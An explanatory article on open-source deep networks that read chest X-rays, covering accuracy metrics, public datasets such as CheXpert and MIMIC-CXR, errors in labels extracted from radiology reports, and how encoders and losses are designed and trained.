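# Open-source deep networks for reading chest X-rays: how they are built, how they perform across hospitals, and what makes them unsafe

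## Chest X-rays, the networks that read them, and how accuracy is measured

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is the flat image of the lungs, heart and ribs that a beam of X-rays leaves on a detector after passing through the body. It is the most common imaging examination in the world. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) puts the number at over two billion a year. Since about 2017, researchers have trained deep neural networks to pick out abnormalities in these images. These networks are programs that adjust millions of internal numbers, called weights, until their outputs match a large set of labelled examples. "Open-source" here means that anyone can download a network's code and trained weights and run it on their own computers, though the licence may limit what they use it for. X-Raydar, one of the broadest open-source networks, takes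 one frontal image and returns a probability for each of 37 findings. A team led from the University of Warwick developed it from more than 2.5 million studies at six National Health Service hospitals in the UK.

A finding is something visible on the radiograph that a reader would report. Examples are fluid between the lung and the chest wall (pleural effusion), air in the same space (pneumothorax, a collapsed lung) and an enlarged heart shadow (cardiomegaly). Bustos, Salinas and colleagues (2019), who released a large Spanish collection of images in *PadChest*, distinguish findings from diseases because diagnosing a disease such as pneumonia also depends on symptoms, blood tests and physical examination. They argue that it may therefore be unrealistic to expect a network to match doctors at diagnosis from the image alone. Most datasets still include a "pneumonia" label.

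### What the image shows, and what it hides

Air stops few X-rays, so healthy lungs come out dark, while bone, fluid and the heart stop more and come out pale. Each point of the image adds up everything the beam crossed, which is the main reason the images are hard to read. *Chest radiographs and machine learning* (Jones, Buchlak and colleagues, 2021) reports that the ribs and the mediastinum (the heart, great vessels and other tissue between the lungs) obscure up to 40% of the lung. A small nodule behind the heart may barely change the brightness there. The images are even harder to read if the patient has not breathed in fully, is slightly turned, or is lying under tubes and wires.

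Networks have the same difficulties. In *International Multicenter Validation of an Expanded AI Diagnostic System for 18 Pathologies*, the developers of one system reviewed its errors and found that it had missed widening of the mediastinum in patients who were rotated or had taken a shallow breath. It had also missed lung cavities under a centimetre across that lay partly behind the collarbone or upper ribs.

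Human readers also miss many findings. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* cites a miss rate of 19–22% for lung cancers on chest radiographs. In an emergency department study, *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies*, the radiology residents as a group scored as absent roughly 20–30% of the effusions, pneumonias and pneumothoraces that at least one board-certified radiologist had marked, and residents from other specialties missed more. That study judged the residents against radiologists' readings of the same images, so some of the "missed" findings may never have been there. The same problem arises in every test of a network. Whatever a test counts as the truth is called the reference standard. It may be a radiologist's original report, the agreed opinion of a panel, or a CT scan, which shows the chest in slices and so avoids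 the overlap seen on an X-ray.

The patient's position also changes the image. For a posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient stands with the chest against the detector and the beam enters through the back. For an anteroposterior (AP) view, the beam enters through the front. Staff often take AP views at the bedside with a mobile machine because the patient is too ill to stand. The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so in an AP view it is further from the detector and casts a larger shadow. Bustos and colleagues warn that a network trained on few AP images may report cardiomegaly when the heart only looks enlarged because of the projection. The fluid in an effusion settles at the base of the lung with a curved upper edge when the patient stands, but spreads into a vague haze when the patient lies down.

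AP views are common. Portable AP examinations supplied about a third of the images in the largest public collection, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*. Most of the other images came from examinations that paired a PA view with a lateral (side) view. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the lateral view, which is unavailable to a network that accepts only frontal images.

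### What a network takes in and puts out

A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, so these networks are multi-label classifiers, which give each finding its own probability between 0 and 1. One image might get 0.85 for effusion, 0.60 for cardiomegaly and 0.02 for pneumothorax. These probabilities need not add up to one, unlike those of an ordinary photograph classifier, which picks one category out of many. The training labels also have a separate value for each finding. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) gave each image a 0 or 1 for each of eight abnormalities, with all zeros meaning "normal".

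The networks usually receive only the image, whereas a radiologist normally also has the reason for the examination and the patient's earlier images. Newer systems, which Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026) review in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, combine an image network with a large language model so that they can draft a report or take clinical notes into account. These systems need further tests because a paragraph of text is harder to score than a probability.

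Classifiers also differ in breadth. Jones and colleagues call a system "narrow" if it looks for one finding or a handful, and "comprehensive" if it covers most of what a human reader would be expected to report. They favor comprehensive systems partly because narrow ones can delay other urgent cases. If a hospital uses a pneumothorax detector to decide which images a radiologist reads first, images showing other emergencies, such as free gas under the diaphragm from a perforated bowel, move back in the queue. Several of these authors worked for companies that build comprehensive systems, but the point holds regardless. X-Raydar's list of findings includes lung and pleural abnormalities, rib fractures, scoliosis, dilated bowel and medical objects such as tubes. Many findings on a long list are rare, which makes them hard for a classifier to learn and hard to test.

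### Measuring accuracy

All the usual accuracy measures can be calculated from one small table. In this invented example, a network scores 1,000 patients for pleural effusion, and 100 of them have one. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the network gives only four different scores.

| Network's score | Patients with effusion | Patients without | Share with effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
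| 0.60 | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| 0.20 | 15 | 210 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 600 | 1% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

To turn scores into a yes or no, someone has to choose a **threshold**, the score above which the network reports the finding as present. At a threshold of 0.5, the network flags the 170 patients in the top two rows.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the finding whom the network flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
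- **Specificity** is the share of patients without it whom the network leaves unflagged: 810 of 900, or 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who have the finding: 80 of 170, or 47%. More than half of the alarms are false, despite the respectable figures above.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, 85%. Plain accuracy (the share of all answers that are right) is 89% here, but a network that never flagged anybody would reach 90%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as a coin toss.
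- **F1**, common in computer science papers, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value: 0.59 in this case.

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises sensitivity to 95%, but specificity falls to 67% and three in four positive results are false. The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an effusion than to send someone for an unnecessary second look.

The **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC) covers all thresholds, so none has to be chosen. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. The table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The patient with the effusion scores higher in 77,000 of them and ties in 9,750, so the AUC is (77,000 + 4,875) / 90,000, or about 0.91. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and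 a perfect network would get 1.0.

**Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. The invented network is poorly calibrated because all its scores are too high. Only 33% of the patients it scores at 0.60 have an effusion, and only 7% of those it scores at 0.20. The AUC is unaffected because it depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing the four scores with 0.80, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.01 would make the network almost perfectly calibrated and leave the AUC at 0.91. So even when the AUC is high, a score of 0.60 may not mean a 60% chance of effusion.

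Human readers also have thresholds, though unstated ones. In *Leveraging Deep Learning Decision-Support System in Specialized Oncology Center*, five radiologists looked for lung lesions in 300 images. The most cautious found 29% of the lesions and raised no false alarms. But caution explains only part of the difference between the radiologists. Two of the others had nearly the same specificity, 97% and 97.5%, yet one found 45% of the lesions and the other 81%, which looks like a real difference in skill. The study's own network reached 91% sensitivity at 77.5% specificity. It found more lesions than any of the five radiologists but raised far more false alarms, and these two figures alone are not enough to tell whether it was better than the best radiologist.

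### Where the images come from

An internal test uses patients who were not in the training data but come from the hospitals that supplied it, and an external test uses patients from a hospital that supplied none. External tests are more informative for anyone considering using a network elsewhere, because scanners, patients and reporting habits vary between hospitals. Researchers rely heavily on five public collections for both kinds of test. For example, X-Raydar's developers used the MIMIC-CXR images from Boston as their external test.

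The remaining two of the five are Stanford's images, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released in *CheXpert*, and a smaller set from Hanoi, which Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020) released in *VinDr-CXR*. Radiologists re-examined every image for the Hanoi set.

| Dataset | Hospital | Size | Source of labels | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, US | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | Software, from reports | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
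| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Software, from reports; five radiologists for a 500-study test set | Irvin and colleagues |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, US | 377,110 images, 65,379 patients | Full reports; labels added later by software | Johnson and colleagues |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, Spain | Over 160,000 images, 67,000 patients | Physicians for 27% of reports, software for the rest | Bustos and colleagues |
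| VinDr-CXR | Hospital 108 and Hanoi Medical University Hospital, Vietnam | 18,000 images | Radiologists: three per training image, a consensus of five for each test image | Nguyen and colleagues |

MIMIC-CXR first came out without labels. In a companion release, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) added 14 labels by running two labelling programs over the reports. The collection is still heavily used. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025), for example, uses it as its main dataset, with a newer set of 26 labels that other researchers have since expanded to 40. Labels that software extracts from reports contain errors, and the error rate varies by finding.

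The patients differ between collections at least as much as the labels do. In CheXpert's training set, only 9% of studies are labeled "no finding" and 40% show a pleural effusion. In VinDr-CXR's training set, 71% of images have no finding and 4% show an effusion. These differences directly affect positive predictive value. If the invented network, at its threshold of 0.5, had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both places, about 84% of its alarms would be right at CheXpert's rate of effusions and about 26% at VinDr-CXR's. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC do not depend on how common a finding is, which is one reason researchers prefer to report them, but a clinician facing an alarm needs the positive predictive value.

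Test sets can also contain too few cases of a finding to estimate a network's sensitivity to it. VinDr-CXR has the most careful labels of the five datasets, but its 3,000 test images include only two broken collarbones and no cases of fluid in the lung tissue (oedema), which CheXpert's labels record in 26% of studies.

### How the field began

Modern work on networks that read chest X-rays dates from 2017, when Wang and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray8, a set of 108,948 frontal images with eight labels that their software had mined from the accompanying reports. The largest public set before it had 7,470 images. An extension to 14 labels, ChestX-ray14, quickly became the standard training set. Wang and colleagues themselves called fully automated reading a "strenuous task".

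A widely noticed 2018 study by Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford compared CheXNeXt, a network trained on ChestX-ray14, with nine radiologists, six board-certified and three still in training. They read 420 images chosen to include at least 50 cases of each original label, and the majority vote of three chest specialists was the reference standard. CheXNeXt had a higher AUC than the radiologists for atelectasis, or partial collapse of the lung (0.862 against 0.808). The radiologists did better on cardiomegaly (0.888 against 0.831), hiatal hernia (0.985 against 0.851) and emphysema (0.911 against 0.704). The differences for the other ten findings were not statistically significant, and the paper counted all ten as radiologist-level performance.

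That count is generous. The radiologists' AUC for fibrosis was well above the network's, 0.897 to 0.806, and fibrosis was among the ten only because, with just 420 images, the interval around the difference barely reached zero. The radiologists' AUCs were also approximate, because each reader answered only yes or no and the team had to fit a curve through nine points. The readers worked without the patient's history or earlier images, and at about half the usual resolution. Labeling the set took a radiologist 240 minutes on average and the network a minute and a half. All 420 images came from the institution that supplied the training data, so this was an internal test. Rajpurkar and colleagues left testing at other hospitals to later work.

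## Turning radiologists' reports into training labels

To train a network like X-Raydar, developers need a 0 or a 1 for every finding on every image, and reviewing two million X-rays again would take too long. Hospitals keep radiologists' original reports with the images, so developers can label a whole archive with software that turns the text into zeros and ones. Most large chest X-ray networks learn from these report-derived labels.

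Labelling images from their reports saves time because software can read the reports. Annotating a report by hand takes about as long as annotating the image. *Development of image-based decision support systems* gives an average of 39.4 seconds per report for research assistants at University Hospital Bonn, and the radiologists in the CheXNeXt study needed about 34 seconds per image. At the Bonn pace, one person would need about 21,000 hours, or more than ten working years, to annotate the 1,940,508 usable reports in X-Raydar's archive. People annotated 27,781 reports to train and test X-Raydar's labeller, which would take about 300 hours at the same pace.

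### From an archive of text to labelled images

Developers start by choosing a list of findings. X-Raydar's 37 findings follow two standard vocabularies, the Fleischner Society's glossary for chest imaging and RadLex, which covers radiology in general. The X-Raydar project page gives example phrases for each finding. Those for pleural effusion include "blunting of costophrenic angle", the loss of the sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs. "Parenchymal opacification" (pale areas in the lung tissue) covers both consolidation, where something other than air fills the air spaces, and pulmonary oedema. A network trained on these labels therefore gives one score for both, although doctors treat the two conditions differently. X-Raydar's list has no entry for pneumonia, but CheXpert's 14 labels include one, which Irvin and colleagues used for images that suggested infection as the main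 diagnosis.

Standard vocabularies cover only part of what radiologists write. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, cite an analysis in which the RadLex vocabulary lacked nearly a third of the terms that clinicians used. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Development and multicenter validation of chest X-ray radiography interpretations*, built their list from the reports instead. A language model sorted the terms in 74,082 patients' reports into more than 40 groups, which two radiologists and an engineer then corrected and merged. They kept only groups that came from more than 50 patients, except for lung cavities, which are rare but important. This left 25 findings. The method provides enough training examples for nearly every finding on the list, but most rare findings get no label of their own.

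People then annotate a sample of reports by hand. For X-Raydar, annotators labelled 23,230 reports to train the labeller and 4,551, from all six hospitals, to test it. The project has since released 29,756 reports in which annotators marked the words that express each finding, using 45 categories. People largely agree on what a report means. In Bonn, a radiology resident and the research assistants independently labelled the same 500 reports and agreed about 97% of the time. According to *Transformer-based structuring of free-text radiology report databases*, the assistants had learned to go by context rather than single words.

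The developers used the hand-annotated reports to train X-Raydar-NLP, a text classifier that labels a report yes or no for each of the 37 findings. They then ran it on the archive and attached each report's labels to the frontal image from the same examination. More than half a million of the studies had no usable report.

Bustos and colleagues used much the same method for PadChest. Their labeller, trained on the 27,593 reports that physicians had annotated, reached an F1 of 0.93 on reports not used in training. That score is pooled across all labels, so it mostly reflects performance on common findings. They also point out that one report covers every view taken in a study. If a radiologist saw a small effusion only on the lateral view, the frontal image still gets the effusion label.

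### The CheXpert labeller and its rules

Irvin and colleagues wrote rules to label reports instead of training a classifier. Their labeller works on the "impression", the short summary at the end of a report, and has three stages.

1. It looks for mentions of each finding, using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled.
2. It classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, using rules about the grammar of the sentence. A mention that matches no rule counts as positive.
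3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the finding positive. Failing that, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, a negated one makes it negative. A finding with no mention stays blank, and most researchers then treat it as absent.

In the second stage, the labeller checks for phrases like "cannot exclude" before it looks for negations, and marks the mention as uncertain if it finds one. Otherwise, a rule that treats "exclude" as a negation would mark the pneumothorax in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as absent.

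On 1,000 Stanford reports, the labeller's pooled F1 was 0.97 for spotting mentions, 0.95 for negation and 0.85 for uncertainty. It did less well on reports from Boston. When Johnson and colleagues compared it with a radiologist's reading of 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, it recognised only 71% of the negated mentions of pneumonia and none of the 14 uncertain mentions of cardiomegaly. Its F1 for uncertain pneumonia was 0.47, against 0.82 at Stanford. Some of these counts are small, but the drop for pneumonia is large enough to suggest that rules written around one hospital's phrasing work less well at another.

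Developers also have to decide how to treat findings labelled "uncertain". The choice matters for pneumonia because CheXpert's training set has 15,658 uncertain studies and only 4,576 positive ones. Irvin and colleagues compared several options. For atelectasis, counting uncertain mentions as positive gave an AUC of 0.858, and counting them as negative gave 0.811. For consolidation, counting them as negative gave the higher AUC (0.932, against 0.899), although the difference was not statistically significant. They trace this to a common phrase, "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the labeller marks as uncertain for both findings. When radiologists looked at the images, they often settled on atelectasis. Although no single policy suits every finding, *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* still follows the usual practice of counting every uncertain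 mention as negative. Applied to the full CheXpert training set, that would label as negative more than three-quarters of the studies with possible or definite pneumonia.

### How "no pneumonia" became pneumonia

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a MIMIC-CXR report that the labeller got wrong. The patient had Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and came in with a fever, so the clinicians wanted to check for pneumonia. The radiologist described well-aerated lungs and a bulky mediastinum, unchanged and consistent with the lymphoma, and concluded, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia." The labeller still labelled the image positive for pneumonia.

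The phrase list matches two words in the sentence, "consolidation" and "pneumonia". "No" modifies "consolidation", while "pneumonia" comes later, after "to suggest". Most likely no negation rule reached "pneumonia", so it got the default label, positive. The image also has a positive label for a lung lesion, which Rafferty and Rajan rename "lung cancer". This second label is harder to explain, because the impression doesn't mention a lesion, and Johnson and colleagues used the impression whenever a report had one.

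A second report in the same paper ends with almost the same sentence and also has a pneumonia label. If the rules fail on a stock phrase in one report, they will probably fail on it in every report that uses it.

Better rules could catch this one. The labeller in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), which also uses keywords and rules, applies a negation across the clause until a semicolon, contrast word or similar break ends it. That would probably cover "pneumonia" here.

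### Labellers built on language models

Rules only cover phrasings that their writers foresaw. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) notes that rule-based labellers recognise uncertainty only from explicit markers such as "possibly", and cannot estimate how likely a finding is. A trained labeller can learn other phrasings from its examples, but its quality depends on where those examples came from. CheXpert++, for example, learned from the CheXpert labeller's output and agrees with it about 99.8% of the time, so it must repeat nearly all of that labeller's mistakes. *CheXbert* (2020) reports that CheXpert++ improved after one further round of training on expert-labelled sentences.

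Large language models such as GPT-4 need only written instructions to label reports. Chavoshi and colleagues cite 95–98% agreement with experts when GPT-4 extracted cancer findings from CT reports. For chest X-rays, EMJ's *Study Finds Age-Related Bias in NLP Tools for Chest X-ray Annotation* reports accuracies from 82.9% to 94.3% for four labellers, including CheXpert and GPT-4. All four did poorly on reports about patients over 80. Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?* that there are few independent tests on children's reports.

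A labeller's false positives, like a network's, are most harmful when a finding is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reports describe a finding, and a labeller catches all of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then produces 490 false positive labels and 200 true positive ones.

The same arithmetic distorts tests. Chavoshi and colleagues simulated a perfect network and scored it against labels from an imperfect language model. With 1,000 true cases among 10,000 patients and a labeller specificity of 90%, the labels contain 900 false positives. The network correctly flags 1,000 of the 1,900 "positive" patients, so its sensitivity appears to be 53%. (The paper's abstract attaches this figure to a specificity of 95%, at which the arithmetic gives 69%.)

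Having people check the output can limit the damage. For *PadChest-GR* (2024), a language model split each report into sentences about single findings, and radiologists then reviewed the positive ones and drew boxes around the findings on the images. This kind of review is practical for a small, carefully built dataset but not for an archive of two million reports.

### Two radiologists check the labels

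Rafferty and Rajan also measured how often the public labels are wrong. Two board-certified radiologists each looked at 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with 20 images per dataset for each of six labels, and recorded whether they agreed with each image's label. The table gives the share of labels each radiologist agreed with.

| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologists 1 and 2 | CheXpert, radiologists 1 and 2 |
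|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Cardiomegaly | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Overall, they rejected between 41% and 51% of the labels. They rejected labels for lung cancer, pneumothorax and pneumonia most often. The renaming probably contributed to the lung cancer result, since a benign nodule is a lung lesion but not a cancer.

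The audit mainly shows how far to trust a positive label, because five of the six groups consisted of images labeled positive. Most labels in an archive are negative, so these figures do not mean that half of all the labels in the two datasets are wrong. With only 20 images per group, each percentage is also rough, and the radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images.

Rafferty and Rajan checked the original report when at least one radiologist rejected a label. The report supported the radiologist's view in 64 of 70 cases in CheXpert and 61 of 71 in MIMIC-CXR, although the published categories for MIMIC-CXR add up to 74. So most of the bad labels in this sample seem to come from the labeller rather than the radiologists who wrote the reports.

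The number of negated mentions may explain much of why this seems to conflict with the labeller's good scores on text. MIMIC-CXR's labels mark pneumothorax as negated in 42,335 studies and as present in 9,317. In the 687-report check, the CheXpert labeller failed to recognise about 9% of negated pneumothoraces. If it failed equally often across the archive and most of the failures were labelled positive, up to about 4,000 of the positive labels (over 40%) would be false.

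### Three kinds of error

A label can be wrong because the labeller misreads the report, the radiologist leaves out something visible, or the radiologist reports something that this image does not show. A better labeller can prevent only the first kind of error.

**Omissions** are common because reports are short. The 500,000 chest X-ray reports from Glasgow hospitals used in *Supervised and unsupervised language modelling in Chest X-Ray radiological reports* averaged 33 words, too few to go through 37 findings one by one. Radiologists write about what matters for the patient's care at that moment. For *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labelled 1,000 images and another labelled the matching reports. The image readers marked a device or foreign body in 186 studies, and the report readers in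 only 81. For cardiomegaly, the numbers were 121 and 37. In 239 studies, the report was normal but the image reader had seen something abnormal. Most of the omitted findings were ones that called for no action, such as catheters, age-related changes in the spine or anything unchanged since the last X-ray.

Omissions matter more for some findings than for others. Radiologists routinely write "no pneumothorax", so many negative labels for pneumothorax are based on an explicit statement. They rarely write "no atelectasis". In MIMIC-CXR, only 0.4% of studies have a negated mention of atelectasis and about three-quarters don't mention it at all, so nearly all its negative labels come from reports that omit it.

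**Findings that are not visible on the image** get into reports because the radiologist has other information about the patient, such as earlier images. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compared a radiologist's labels for 500 Stanford report summaries with the majority vote of five radiologists who saw only the images. In 65 studies the report described a pleural effusion that the panel did not see, and in 49 it described oedema that the panel did not see. Often the reporting radiologist had compared the image with an earlier one and written "decreased" or "trace residual". The patient may well have had a little fluid left, so the label can be correct, but a network cannot learn to detect fluid from an image that does not show it.

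In the same comparison, the panel saw cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in 101 studies whose report label was negative. In intensive care, where patients have repeated X-rays, radiologists often stop mentioning an enlarged heart unless it changes. In other cases, the radiologist had mentioned it in the body of the report but not in the summary.

### Which errors more data can average out

Some errors do little harm in a large enough dataset. Suppose a labeller misses a share *a* of the images that have a finding and wrongly marks a share *b* of those that do not, and suppose that nothing else about the image affects these mistakes. If *p* is the true probability that an image with a certain appearance has the finding, a network with unlimited training data would learn the score

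*q* = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05, an image with a true probability of 0.9 would score 0.725, and one with 0.1 would score 0.125. The network is badly calibrated, and more data will not fix that. But as long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, the scores are still in the right order, so the AUC is not reduced.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Irvin and colleagues compared both their trained network and the report labels with the verdict of five radiologists. The network did at least as well as the labels on four of five findings, all except atelectasis, even when the researchers counted every uncertain label as correct. They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, but a network that copied its labels' mistakes would probably not do this well.

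Labeling mistakes don't average out when they depend on what is in the image, and omissions usually depend on it. Suppose a bedside X-ray from intensive care has a 0.8 probability of showing cardiomegaly, but radiologists mention cardiomegaly in such images only 30% of the time when it is present. An outpatient's X-ray has a probability of 0.4, and radiologists mention it 90% of the time when it is present. If there are no false positives, the network learns scores of 0.24 and 0.36, which puts the two patients in the wrong order. More training data would not correct the order, because it would only bring the scores closer to those values.

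A one-off misreading of an odd sentence behaves like random noise, but false labels from the stock phrase about pneumonia are concentrated on one type of image, because radiologists write it when someone suspected an infection and the lungs were clear. Findings carried over from earlier X-rays also cluster, in patients who have had several X-rays. These patients often have tubes or drains, which a network can learn to use in place of the finding.

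Jain and colleagues tried to correct for these patterns. They used the output of an image network to train their labeller, VisualCheXbert, to predict from a report's text what a radiologist would see on the image. Its average F1 against the five-radiologist panel was 0.14 higher than that of an approach using the CheXpert labeller. But when VisualCheXbert adds a finding that the radiologist never mentioned, the label is an educated guess. For a test set, at least, it is safer to have radiologists look at the images.

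Making a test set bigger does not help either. In another of Chavoshi and colleagues' simulations, the network's true sensitivity was 95% and one patient in ten had the finding. Once the labeller's specificity fell below 95%, all 5,000 simulated tests underestimated the network's sensitivity. The simulation assumes that the network and the labeller make mistakes independently. A network trained on the same labeller's output may repeat the labeller's mistakes, which the test then counts as correct answers. When a study treats radiologists' old reports as a full account of what they saw, omissions make the radiologists look less accurate than they are.

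## How the image networks are designed and trained

Training can begin once every image in an archive has a label of zero or one for each finding. In nearly all open classifiers, an encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, called a head, turns that list into one probability per finding. The networks differ mainly in the encoder's design and training data.

### From pixels to probabilities

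A digital radiograph is usually more than 2,000 pixels along each side, but most networks work on a smaller copy, often 224 × 224 pixels, because memory and computing time grow with the number of pixels. If the image covers 40 cm of the patient, each pixel of the smaller copy covers about 1.8 mm, which is wider than the fine line at the edge of a small pneumothorax. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight models in *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets* and suspect that low resolution made one of them, CheXzero, less sensitive to subtle findings. CheXzero also divides the smaller copy into patches 32 pixels wide, so its encoder starts from 49 squares, each covering nearly 6 cm of the patient from side to side.

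Encoders come in two main designs. One is the convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, typically 3 × 3, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the nine weights by the nine pixels beneath them and adds up the results. If the left column of the grid holds −1s, the middle column 0s and the right column 1s, the sum is large wherever a dark area has a paler one to its right, such as where lung meets heart. Training sets these weights. Each layer applies many such grids to the output of the layer before, so later layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The grid of output positions, called a map, also shrinks through the network. DenseNet-121, for years a common choice for chest X-rays, ends with a 7 × 7 map that holds 1,024 numbers at each position.

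A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer then updates each list with a weighted average of the others, and the weights depend on what the patches contain. The transformer can therefore relate distant parts of the image, such as the two lung bases, from the first layer. A convolutional network needs many layers to connect them.

Pooling then reduces the map to one list of numbers for the whole image. DenseNet-121 averages each feature over the map's 49 positions, which leaves 1,024 numbers. Averaging can weaken the signal from a small finding, because a nodule that raises a feature at only one position raises the average by a forty-ninth as much. Taking the maximum preserves that signal, but also any spurious bright spot. *Med-AR* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a head called ML-Decoder, which learns a separate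 query for each finding. The query determines which parts of the map count towards that finding's score.

Finally, the head computes a raw score *s* for each finding, usually a weighted sum of the pooled numbers, and passes it through the sigmoid function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

The network applies a separate sigmoid function to the raw score for each finding, so the probabilities need not add up to one. A raw score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −3 becomes 0.05.

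### What training minimises

Training changes the weights in small steps. For each batch of images, the program computes a loss, a number that grows as the probabilities move away from the labels. It works out how the loss would change with each weight and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The standard loss for multi-label networks is binary cross-entropy, summed over the findings:

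*L* = −Σᵢ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

Here *y*ᵢ is the label for finding *i*, 0 or 1, and *p*ᵢ is the network's probability. For example, an image might score 0.85 for effusion, 0.60 for cardiomegaly and 0.02 for pneumothorax, with labels of 1, 1 and 0. The three terms are then 0.16, 0.51 and 0.02. If the labeller had misread the report and marked pneumothorax as present, the last term would be 3.91, several times the other two together. The slope of each term with respect to its raw score is *p* − *y*, so the false label would push the pneumothorax score up by an amount proportional to 0.98, compared with 0.15 for the correct effusion label. A single wrong label can dominate what the network learns from an image, and only many correct labels on similar images will offset it.

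Rare findings cause a different difficulty. If one image in 1,000 shows a finding, a network can reach a low loss by giving every image a probability near 0.001. Developers often respond by multiplying the loss on positive images by a weight *w*. This changes the meaning of the scores. For an image whose true probability is *p*, the best score under the weighted loss is

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

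With *w* = 49, an image with a 2% chance of showing the finding should score 0.5. Like random labelling errors, this weighting makes the scores miscalibrated but does not change their order.

Prabhu and colleagues use gentler weights, counting positive images at most about 2.7 times as heavily as negative ones, and add an "asymmetric" loss that reduces the influence of easy negatives. The loss subtracts 0.05 from each negative's predicted probability (with a floor of zero) and multiplies that negative's loss by the fourth power of the result. A negative that scores 0.05 or less then adds nothing to the loss. One that scores 0.9 counts about 40 times as much as one that scores 0.5, compared with about three times under plain cross-entropy. This concentrates training on the hard cases, but some of them will be images that show the finding and whose reports never mention it, so the loss also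 gives these mislabelled images more influence relative to the easy negatives.

The datasets that developers combine also differ in which findings they label. CheXpert, for instance, has a label for fractures, and ChestX-ray14 does not. Developers usually handle this with masking, which multiplies each term of the loss by 1 if the dataset labels that finding and by 0 if it does not. A ChestX-ray14 image then has no effect on the fracture output. Without the mask, training would treat every fracture in that dataset as absent. Masking cannot help when two datasets use the same word for different things, as they may for "pneumonia".

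### One archive or many datasets

X-Raydar's developers avoided mismatched labels by using one labeller and one list of findings throughout. They trained the image network on 1,694,921 frontal images and used another 89,238 for validation, the checks that guide choices during training. The size of the training set matters most for rare findings. A finding that appears in 0.1% of images would have about 1,700 examples in X-Raydar's training set and about 110 in the whole of ChestX-ray14. The drawback is uniformity, since all the images come from three NHS trusts and a systematic mistake by the labeller affects the entire archive.

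Few research groups can get such an archive. A team at Arizona State University instead pooled public datasets, each with its own labels. *Foundation Ark* (Ma, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, and later versions are called Ark+. The larger model used 704,363 images from six datasets: MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14, VinDr-CXR, a pneumonia set from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) and a small set from Shenzhen. The network has one shared encoder and six heads, one per dataset, so the team could keep each dataset's labels rather than translate them into a common list.

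1. A network called the student, which starts from weights learned on ordinary photographs, makes one pass through the first dataset. Only that dataset's head contributes a classification loss, but the shared encoder changes too.
2. At the end of the pass, a second network with the same design, the teacher, moves part of the way towards the student. Its new weights are α × (its old weights) + (1 − α) × (the student's weights), where α is a number between 0 and 1. The teacher is thus a running average of the student's past states.
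3. The student moves on to the second dataset and the second head. Throughout training, each image also goes through the teacher, and an extra "consistency" loss penalises the student if its features drift away from the teacher's.
4. After the sixth dataset, the cycle starts again from the first.

The repetition is meant to prevent forgetting. A network that trains on one dataset and then another tends to get worse at the first, but here the network soon returns to the first dataset, and the teacher limits how far it drifts in between. Ma and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of mixing images from all the datasets in every batch, but the network hardly converged. They suspect that adding up the losses of all the heads weakened the signal to the encoder.

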